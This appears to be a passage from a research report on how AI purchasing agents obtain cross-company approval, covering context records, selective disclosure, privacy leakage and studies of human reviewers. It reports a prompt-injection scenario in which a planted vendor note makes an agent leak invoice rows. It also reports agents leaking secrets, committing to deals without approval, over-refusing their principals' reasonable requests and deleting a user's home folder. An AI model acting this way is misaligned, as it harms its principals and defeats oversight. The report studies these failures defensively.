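The dispute would normally cover the whole $21,300, not just the $1,300 excess. The supplier can't usually make an unauthorised order valid by cutting $1,300 from the bill, because the manufacturer never offered to buy rushed parts for $20,000. The companies could agree to a smaller fee, but that would be a new deal. If the manufacturer learns what happened and installs the parts anyway, it will probably owe the full amount.

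The token's wording could also decide the case. If it said "$20,000 for goods" and the parts cost $18,400, the supplier could reasonably think that the $2,900 rush fee didn't count towards the limit. Article 8 of the Model Law might not protect the manufacturer either, because a company should expect that a rush fee could push an order slightly over a limit. A procedure agreed in advance under Article 7 would therefore protect the manufacturer better.

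The supplier's manager must still agree to release the reserved stock, and that agreement binds the supplier only if the manager has actual or apparent authority. The supplier's terms must also allow the agent to use the portal. If the manager approves, the supplier may have a valid contract with the manufacturer and still owe compensation to the customer who was expecting those 400 parts.

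## Giving the approver the missing information

The supplier can check which company's agent placed the order and how much that agent may spend. But the supplier's manager still can't see the manufacturer's stopped production line, and has to decide whether to take 400 parts from another customer. The manufacturer's agent has read the machine log and the production staff's messages, so it could send the manager a confidence estimate, such as "96% confident that the company wants this order".

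Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain why such a score is of little use to the supplier. It depends on the conversation the agent read, the weight it gave to each piece of evidence and the reasoning that followed, and all of that stays with the manufacturer. The supplier has three options:

- trust the score blindly, and so adopt a judgment made under another company's standards
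- rebuild the judgment itself, which is expensive and often impossible without the original instructions
- ask for the evidence, which could expose the manufacturer's internal conversations

Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver takes it at face value. A manager who receives no score knows they lack context and has to find out more. But "96%" looks like a measurement, and a programmer at the supplier might write a rule that accepts any order above 95%.

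They propose that the manufacturer either send a cryptographic summary of its evidence or leave the score out, though they admit that such a summary may not be achievable. They also want systems to keep two results separate. The first is whether the order is within the $20,000 limit, a yes-or-no question that the supplier can check for itself from the signed limits. The second is whether the order is what the manufacturer's staff wanted, which is always an estimate and should be labelled as one by the system.

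### Can trust travel without the data?

Bhatia and Neuman conjecture that this kind of trust can't pass between companies without the underlying data, however good the technology. They don't try to prove it. The conjecture seems right for some scores but too broad for others.

Suppose the score predicted something the supplier could observe later, such as whether the manufacturer would cancel or dispute the order. After 50 orders with a score of 95%, the supplier should have seen two or three problems. If it has seen ten, the scores are too high, because that many would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. If it has seen three, it has some reason to rely on the next score without reading any of the manufacturer's messages. Lenders use credit scores similarly. They don't see every bill a borrower has paid, but they know how often people with that score have defaulted.

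Bhatia and Neuman reply that nobody can observe afterwards whether an action matched what a person wanted, and that complaints and cancellations only show what people will tolerate. This is a good reason to distrust scores for intent. But the supplier's manager mostly needs to know whether the line has stopped and whether the manufacturer will pay, and somebody can check both later. A track record takes time to build, though, and the manufacturer can undermine it overnight by changing the agent's AI model.

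A guarantee can also replace data. The manufacturer could promise to cover the other customer's losses if its own line turns out to have been running. The supplier can then act without seeing the factory, provided it believes that the manufacturer can pay and that a court would enforce the promise.

A receiver that can believe a short message may still need more detail to make a good decision. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten AI models that traded in simulated markets, varying only how much each agent knew about the others. In one game, two agents exchanged goods, and each knew either how the other ranked the goods or the exact value the other placed on them. Exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. In auctions, exact values led sellers to demand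 more and most buyers to offer less, which prevented some profitable trades. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%.

Sometimes more detail led to better results. When two agents had six messages to agree on a price, seven of the ten models did better knowing each other's exact figures than knowing only whether a profitable price existed. When there were ten kinds of goods to exchange instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

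A short signal can therefore be enough, at least for AI agents in simple markets. But the researchers supplied the signals themselves, and the signals were always true. A supplier can't be sure that a customer who wants parts is telling the truth when it says "our line has stopped", so the experiment doesn't refute the conjecture. Bhatia and Neuman are probably right about the score a stranger gives its own judgment. Companies with a track record, a guarantee or checkable facts need to share much less than everything, and sending those facts will usually work better than sending a score.

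### What to put in a context record

A context record contains the facts about a request that the approver receives, with the source of each. The supplier's manager might receive this one:

| Part of the record | Parts order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Ship 400 parts today for $18,400 plus a $2,900 rush fee | Signed order |
| Effect on the manufacturer | The line can restart when the parts arrive | Production director |
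| Effect on the supplier | The parts come out of stock reserved for another customer | Supplier's stock system |
| Reason | The line stopped at 6:10 a.m. because this part was missing | Machine log, read by the agent |
| Unknown | When the other customer needs its parts, and whether 150 would be enough to restart the line | Nobody has checked |
| Questions | Call the production director before 6 p.m. | Manufacturer's contact list |

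Neither company can fill in this table alone, so the supplier's system has to add the reservation before the manager sees the request. The finance lead needs a different version, in which the supplier says another customer may have to wait but doesn't name that customer.

The source matters because, as South points out, people instruct agents through documents, recordings and long email threads, which lack the clear signal of consent that a completed form or a clicked button provides. "The production director wants these parts today" might be a direct instruction or the agent's reading of a complaint about late deliveries. The record should identify the statement as the agent's interpretation and include the sentence the agent relied on.

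The approval form can also list what nobody knows. If the field for harm to other customers is empty, the manager can't tell whether the agent found no harm or never looked, so the form can require either "none found" or "not checked".

The approver also needs a way to ask questions, because nobody can predict everything they will want to know. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, longer conversations partly made up for missing information. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they started with full information. If the manager asks whether 150 parts would be enough for now, the answer might let the supplier split the delivery and keep most of its promise to the other customer. The question should go to someone at the factory, since the agent may just repeat what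 it has already read.

A longer record isn't necessarily better, because an approver with forty requests to get through may read only the first few lines.

### Agreeing on what the fields mean

People can still misread a complete record, because other fields are as ambiguous as "authorised". The manufacturer may write "deadline: Thursday" to mean the parts must arrive on Thursday, while the supplier thinks they must leave the warehouse by then.

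Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define important terms in the agreement between them, including apparently obvious ones such as "delivery" and "place order". The agreement should also settle whose interpretation counts in a dispute, since each company may otherwise claim that its agent behaved correctly. A shared system can also enforce a common message format, which would catch a missing deadline but not one that the companies interpret differently. Reid and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit differences in interpretation, a risk that the security organisation OWASP had already identified.

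A structured acknowledgement of terms gives the companies another chance to notice that they understand an order differently. It works best if the supplier's agent restates the terms instead of copying them. For example, "400 parts leave our warehouse on Thursday at 4 p.m. and arrive on Friday" would reveal the misunderstanding that "deadline: Thursday, accepted" leaves hidden. The manufacturer's agent then compares the restated terms with what its own staff need. This check is weaker if both agents run on the same AI model, because they may misread the order in the same way.

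### How US health insurers ask for evidence

American health insurers have long had to decide whether to approve requests from organisations that know more about the patient than they do. Under prior authorisation, a doctor or hospital asks the insurer to agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The insurer knows its coverage rules, but its reviewer usually decides without meeting the patient.

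Doctors have often learned which documents an insurer wanted only after it refused the request. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, hosts the Da Vinci Project, in which insurers and healthcare providers have developed three linked standards to deal with this. They use FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan:

1. With Coverage Requirements Discovery, the clinic's software tells the insurer about the order, and the insurer's software replies that the scan needs approval and lists the information required.
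2. With Documentation Templates and Rules, the clinic's software downloads the insurer's questionnaire, along with rules for finding the answers in the patient's record. It fills in what it can, such as the date of an earlier X-ray, and the doctor answers the rest.
3. With Prior Authorization Support, the clinic's software submits the request and the supporting documents. The insurer approves it, refuses it or puts it on hold while it gathers more information.

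The supplier could do the same for reserved stock. It would publish a short list of questions, such as whether a line has stopped and how many parts would restart it, and the manufacturer's system would answer them from its records. The manager would get the facts that matter to the decision, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to guess which records to send.

Federal rules now push insurers in this direction. A January 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives the insurers it covers until 1 January 2027 to meet most of its requirements for software connections. Since 1 January 2026, those insurers have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard requests within seven calendar days. Insurers that sell plans on the federal marketplaces are exempt from these time limits (CMS fact sheet, 2024). Insurers must also give a specific reason for each refusal,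 according to *CMS Releases Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule*, a summary from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. The American Society of Hematology notes that the rule does not cover drugs, commercial insurers or traditional Medicare.

#### How often insurers refuse valid requests

The best official evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), began with a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. A legal summary co-written by Pandya gives the final sample as 247 after exclusions. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them.

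The watchdog estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the estimate as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals that week, or nearly 85,000 a year at that rate.

These are shares of refusals, and Medicare Advantage insurers refused only about 5% of requests in 2018. If both rates applied to the same year, insurers would have refused about 0.65% of all requests, or roughly one in 150, even though those requests met the rules. The study looked only at refusals, so it can't show how many requests insurers approved but should have refused.

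The HHS Office of Inspector General found two common causes. Some insurers applied medical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before more advanced imaging. In other cases, the insurer claimed the request lacked documents, although the records it already had were sufficient.

Better data exchange would only partly address these causes. A questionnaire that links each requirement to the record that satisfies it would make a reviewer less likely to overlook a document. But an insurer could also include the requirement for an unnecessary X-ray, and software would then enforce it more consistently. Insurers may also profit from refusals, a concern the watchdog raised, so some may have little incentive to find the missing page. The supplier's manager has the opposite incentive, because accepting the order earns $2,900.

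### Which facts should cross the boundary

Asking for evidence also creates a privacy problem. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a person's AI assistant tries to rent a flat. A letting agency normally checks a tenant's identity, job and finances, but this agency's agent demands the tenant's entire bank history and biometric identification.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what is wrong with the demand. It holds that a flow of information has to follow the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Patients expect to tell their doctors about their health. If a doctor passes the same facts to a patient's employer, the disclosure breaks the norms of medicine because the recipient has changed.

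In the parts order, it is appropriate to tell the supplier's manager that the line has stopped, because the manager has to weigh that against the reservation. It is much less appropriate to tell the supplier's sales team, who could use it to raise the rush fee. The finance lead may reasonably learn that another customer would wait two days, but does not need to know which customer. The two companies can also set terms, for example that the supplier may use the reason only to decide this order and must then delete it.

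Often the right choice is to share a fact in less detail. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of a couple looking for a house. The estate agent needs to know that the couple wants room for guests, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. A simple filter can't do this well because it either passes on or blocks the whole sentence, which contains both the useful information and the private details.

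### How selective disclosure works

Selective disclosure lets the manufacturer reveal some fields of a signed record and hide the rest without breaking the signature. Suppose the manufacturer's system creates one record of the purchase for its finance lead:

| Field | Value | Revealed to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Line status | Stopped since 6:10 a.m. | Yes |
| Parts needed | 400 | Yes |
| Quote from rival A | $44 each, delivery in nine days | No |
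| Quote from rival B | $51 each, delivery in six days | No |

The finance lead sees all four fields. The supplier should see why the order is urgent but not what its rivals charge. A common method uses a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data:

1. For each field, the manufacturer's computer generates a long random value called a salt.
2. It combines the salt with the field's name and value and computes their hash.
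3. It puts the four hashes in a list, shuffles them and signs the list.
4. It sends the supplier the signed list, together with the salt, name and value of the two fields it wants to reveal.
5. The supplier verifies the signature with the manufacturer's trust anchor. It then recomputes the hashes of the two revealed fields and checks that both are in the list.

In symbols, the hash of field i is:

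dᵢ = H(sᵢ, nᵢ, vᵢ)

H is the hash function, sᵢ the salt, nᵢ the field's name and vᵢ its value. If the manufacturer changed "running" to "stopped" after signing, the recomputed hash would not match any hash in the list. SD-JWT, an IETF standard from 2025, works this way, and some payment systems use it to show a shop only the details it needs.

The salt stops the supplier from guessing the hidden values. If rival A's price is between $40 and $60, there are only 2,001 possible prices to the nearest cent. Without a salt, the supplier could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With a random 128-bit salt, it would also have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each price.

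If the order later leads to a dispute, the manufacturer can reveal more by giving an arbitrator the salts for the rival quotes. The arbitrator can then confirm that those quotes were in the record from the start.

The supplier can still learn that two fields are hidden by counting the hashes, unless the manufacturer adds meaningless hashes to disguise the number. If two suppliers see the same signed list, they can compare it and learn that they are handling the same request. A separate signed copy for each supplier, with new salts, would prevent that.

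A more serious problem is that the sender chooses what to hide. If rival A could deliver the parts tomorrow at the normal price, the manager would probably refuse to break a promise to another customer. The manufacturer could hide rival A's quote and send a record whose visible facts were all true. The companies can reduce this risk by agreeing on fields that every urgent request must reveal, such as whether another supplier could deliver in time.

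The signature also shows only who asserted a fact, not whether it is true. A record is more convincing if the signer knows the facts and has no stake in the order. For example, the firm that maintains the factory's machines could sign a record of the production line's status. Reid and colleagues suggest similar certificates that let an agent prove it has enough funds without showing its balance.

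A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, could go further by showing that the manufacturer calculated its 96% score from the evidence in the signed list, using a formula both companies had accepted. This would be one form of the cryptographic summary that Bhatia and Neuman want, but it wouldn't show that the evidence was true or that the formula was good.

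### How often agents reveal too much

Even if the signed record hides a rival's quote, the agent can still reveal it in a message. Several experiments have measured how often AI agents make this kind of mistake.

Gomaa and colleagues gave AI assistants access to the emails, finances and medical records of fictional users. The assistants had to plan a trip, find a home or buy insurance by talking to an outside agent, which asked for private details and gave plausible reasons for wanting them. Across 611 such attacks on 12 users, more capable models generally completed the tasks better and leaked more private information. In the travel tasks, the attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% of the time against GPT-5.

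The assistants were worst at sharing facts in a less detailed form. In the insurance and housing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the raw details in 91% to 94% of attacks where a general description would have been enough. It also leaked unrelated information in 58% to 72% of attacks. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 judged every leak, including its own, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

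Agents can also fail by refusing too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that talked to their principal in one channel and to another party in a second. In one example, an agent selling a used car had to keep the owner's minimum price secret. It could fail even without mentioning a number, by telling the buyer that the owner "seems pretty motivated". Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of tests. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal, such as summarising the principal's notes.

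Li and Shi tried detailed instructions and extra training, but each change that reduced one kind of failure increased the other. If a manufacturer tells its agent to keep everything secret, the supplier's manager may therefore never hear about the stopped line. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates by phone, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 openly available models negotiate refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated principal. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23%.

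In a separate test, a simple rule-based agent obtained on average 70% of the best available gain for its principal. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the principal's limit, the gain fell to zero. This is closer to a worst case than a typical loss, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly that limit and never change its offer. Liu notes that current AI negotiators often fail to exploit such information.

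The simulated opponents also conceded less when they learned that the principal had a deadline or no alternative. A supplier that learns the production line has stopped can infer both, but the manager needs that same information. The manufacturer can protect itself by agreeing on the rush fee before it gives the reason, or by fixing a scale of rush fees in the purchase agreement. The supplier could not then charge more because of the emergency.

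### Keeping secrets away from the other side

The manufacturer can also check what its agent writes before the supplier sees it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, describes a purchasing agent that needs confidential facts to negotiate but mustn't reveal them. A separate system checks each outgoing message against the company's rules, taking into account who will receive it and whether it is tentative discussion or a firm commitment. In one example, it blocks or rewrites a message disclosing that the buyer has almost run out of a part.

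That rule would hide the manager's main reason for approving the parts order, which is that the production line has stopped. The manufacturer would need an exception that included this fact in the context record for this one approver but kept it out of the price negotiation. Liu also tested a software guard on one model, but it did little to increase the share of negotiations that ended correctly without a breach.

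Replacing a secret with a placeholder prevents the agent from leaking it, because the agent never sees it. The supplier's agent could arrange the delivery for "Customer B" while ordinary software outside the AI model keeps the record of who Customer B is. This works for names and account numbers, which an agent rarely needs to understand. It is less suited to prices, because an agent can't bargain sensibly without knowing whether an offer is acceptable.

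Software could instead compare each offer with the hidden limit and tell the agent only whether the offer was within it. The supplier could still work out the limit if the agent passed on those answers. It could find a limit between $15,000 and $25,000, to the nearest $100, in seven questions by halving the range each time. The manufacturer should therefore restrict how many of these answers its agent can give.

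Separate contexts protect one supplier's information from another. If the purchasing agent negotiates with three suppliers in a single conversation history, one of them might use a clever question to get the other two's prices. The manufacturer can instead run a separate copy of the agent for each supplier, with only the facts that supplier may know, and use other software to compare the final offers. The copies can't use a rival's price to bargain unless that software gives them a limited hint, such as "we have a lower offer".

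A neutral reviewer that sees both sides avoids some of these compromises. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that knew both agents' exact values and had no reason to use them against either side. It proposed the exchange with the greatest total gain, which either agent could reject. The results were nearly the best possible, but when the agents negotiated directly on the same markets, they did better with less information.

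The result also depends on the reviewer's goal. In the parts order, a reviewer that counted only the gains to the manufacturer and supplier would favour releasing the parts even if the customer who had reserved them lost more than the two companies gained together.

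## What human reviewers catch and miss

A manager who has all the right facts can still approve the wrong order. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use in April 2026 asked people to approve individual actions. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people review these actions.

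### The same facts arranged differently

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether a better screen helps people spot a harmful request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

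The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

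The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. It began with the user's instructions, highlighted the steps that mattered and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two. For example, it might state that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the instructions.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
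|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Time-ordered log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also approved 1.7 points fewer legitimate requests, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more. They decided about five seconds faster, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.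 The analysis was exploratory and was not registered in advance.

The consequence screen didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. According to the paper, one statement may be too compressed for these cases, and reviewers may need to see the chain itself.

Half the requests in the study were harmful, which is far more than a real approver would see. If 2% of orders were bad and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, people using the consequence screen would stop about 15 of the 20 bad orders in every 1,000 and refuse about 139 of the 980 good ones. Reviewers who rarely see a bad order would probably refuse fewer of both kinds.

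The screen also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, this software caught 69 of 80 harmful requests whose harm depended on earlier steps. When some of the records were missing, it caught only 51. A supplier would usually have incomplete records, because the manufacturer keeps the records of what its agent did before placing the order.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

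*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and watched it work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

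The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. An approver could similarly accept a purchasing agent's order for the wrong part because the agent had compared three suppliers and chosen the cheapest.

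For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the agent's full record and linked each item to its evidence. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
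| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, with 37 correct judgments out of 48 compared with 35 before. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and the intervals for accuracy and time both include no effect.

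The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. The consequence screen in the invoice study showed no verdict, which may be why its users' confidence was more accurate, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Participants in the third study could also open the original websites, and many redid the task themselves, but the supplier's manager can't do either.

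### Reports of lost and leaked files

Experiments can miss mistakes that happen in everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

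The researchers identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked for approval but gave the user too little information. Some reports belong to both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain almost any instruction.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval make up 28% of the total, but this isn't its failure rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many times people used automatic approval, including the times when nothing went wrong, which people rarely report publicly. The counts also don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than an uninformative request, since it may have more reports only because more people use it.

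Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The 80 cases of automatic approval are not evidence of how well people review requests, because nobody reviewed those actions. The collection is more useful as evidence of how approvals go wrong. In the 31 cases, for example, the person saw a command but needed to know what it would do to their files.

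### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many requests.

As with change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove people are careless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one harmful request on average. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Its users do sometimes push back, rejecting 39% of the agent's plans, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

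A better test is to plant a request that the researchers know is bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the fall, though testers who click through requests quickly may also reach their fiftieth sooner.

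Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default, and didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have done them less harm than in their own projects.

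Software practitioners' own accounts also suggest that many approve requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because people tend to describe their own habits favourably.

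Most respondents said they looked harder at requests to change or delete something (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it could fail in the parts order. If the supplier's manager has approved 50 similar orders from the same agent, the one that takes another customer's parts may look just as routine.

### When people set the rules themselves

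Companies can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested one way to do this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

People in one group had to approve each action themselves. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

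The group that set rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but it stopped fewer of the unwanted actions (39.6%) than the group that reviewed everything (59.6%) or the group with the AI model (53.9%). After adjustment, the gap with the group that reviewed everything was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the AI model group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

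People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent left most decisions for them to make later. They then approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions the agent asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. One "unwanted" action was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved. Nobody's real money or data was at risk either. But the result is still a warning for a manufacturer and supplier that plan to settle routine orders by rule and send exceptions to a manager, because this protects the other customer only if the manager is willing to refuse.

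*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found in a simulation that fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The simulation used AI models as approvers and an assumed rate of fatigue, so it is much weaker evidence about people.

### What to put on the approval screen

The approval screen should start with the effect of an action. The supplier's manager could first see "This order takes 400 parts reserved for another customer", with the order number and technical details below. Zhong and colleagues apply this idea to files. Their system holds an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they would affect. The supplier could similarly set the parts aside and ship them only after the manager approves. Holding an action until approval doesn't work for everything, because nobody can take back a secret the agent has revealed.

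The agent's explanation should come after any warning from the company's own software. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the software that runs agents, recommends this order because an agent can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. It also suggests allowing one-tap approval only for requests without a warning, and letting people use a locked phone to refuse requests but not to approve them. In the parts order, the supplier's warning about the reservation should appear above the manufacturer's reason for the rush.

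The screen should add up the effects of related actions. If the agent had already taken 300 parts from the same reservation in two smaller orders, the manager should see that this order would bring the total to 700. The invoice study suggests that a total or one-line summary may not be enough when the harm depends on a longer chain of actions, so the manager should be able to open the individual steps.

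Facts that the context record lists as unknown need their own mark on the screen. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent had failed to find something or had found evidence against it. A green tick should appear only when someone other than the agent has checked the fact.

Finally, the screen should let approvers ask a question, amend the order or narrow their approval, as well as accept or refuse. Four of the 12 people in the first of those studies asked for another option besides accepting or refusing. The manager could narrow an approval by accepting the order only if the other customer agrees to wait. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. The manager might refuse this order but let the agent try again with unreserved stock, or tell it never to ask for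 reserved stock. None of these studies measured whether such choices reduce mistakes.

### Testing reviewers in a second organisation

In all of these studies, the reviewers either supervised an agent working for them or could see its instructions, its records or the computer it was using. None of the studies tested a reviewer in another organisation who had to rely on what the agent's owner chose to send. The supplier's manager might miss more bad orders because they have fewer facts, or might refuse more good ones because they distrust a stranger's agent.

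Researchers could test what reviewers catch and miss by asking people who manage stock for a living to review orders for an imaginary supplier. The researchers would know which orders were bad and would randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the task.

| What to vary | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Information from the buyer | The order alone; the order with verified identity and spending limit; the same with a context record; full access to the buyer's logs |
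| Where the evidence of a problem is | In the supplier's records; in the buyer's records; only in the two combined |
| Honesty of the context record | All true; one important fact missing; one fact false |
| Choices open to the reviewer | Accept or refuse; the same with options to ask, amend or narrow |
| Share of bad orders | 2%; 50% |
| Reviewer's pay | Fixed; a bonus for each order accepted |

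Giving the same reviewers full access to the buyer's logs would show how well they do inside a single company. The difference in accuracy between that version and the one with the context record would measure how much is lost at the boundary between companies. The bonus matters because a real supplier earns money when it approves an action.

The main results would be the share of bad orders approved and the share of good orders refused. The researchers should also record the total time, including waits for answers to questions, and compare reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. They could ask each reviewer to name the most important fact they didn't know, which would show whether people notice what is missing. Harm to the other customer and the amount of confidential information the buyer had to reveal each need a separate score.

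The experiment would need about 455 bad orders per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, the difference between the two fullest screens in the invoice study. That study had 120 per version. If each person reviewed 100 orders and 2% were bad, each version would need about 228 people, and more after accounting for the similarity between one person's decisions. Testing every combination in the table would be impractical, so the researchers could begin with the four levels of information.

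Two companies that already trade with each other could run a cheaper test by agreeing to add a few orders they know are bad to the manager's normal queue. If the manager approved one, software would cancel it before the warehouse shipped anything.

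## Obtaining a decision and tying it to one action

When the purchasing agent needs approval to spend $21,300, the finance lead may be in a meeting or on a train. The request has to reach them wherever they are, and the supplier then needs evidence that the finance lead's decision applies only to this order.

### Reaching someone who isn't using the agent

The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, separate the device on which someone uses a service from the device on which a person signs in and consents. The service contacts that person's identity provider directly, without going through a browser. For the parts order, it could work like this:

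1. The supplier's portal asks the manufacturer's identity provider for the finance lead's approval.
2. The identity provider immediately returns a reference number and sends a notification to the finance lead's phone.
3. The finance lead signs in on the phone and accepts or refuses.
4. The portal gets the result in one of three ways, which Apereo's *OpenID Connect* lists as poll, ping and push. It can keep asking, wait for a notice that the result is ready, or receive the result itself.

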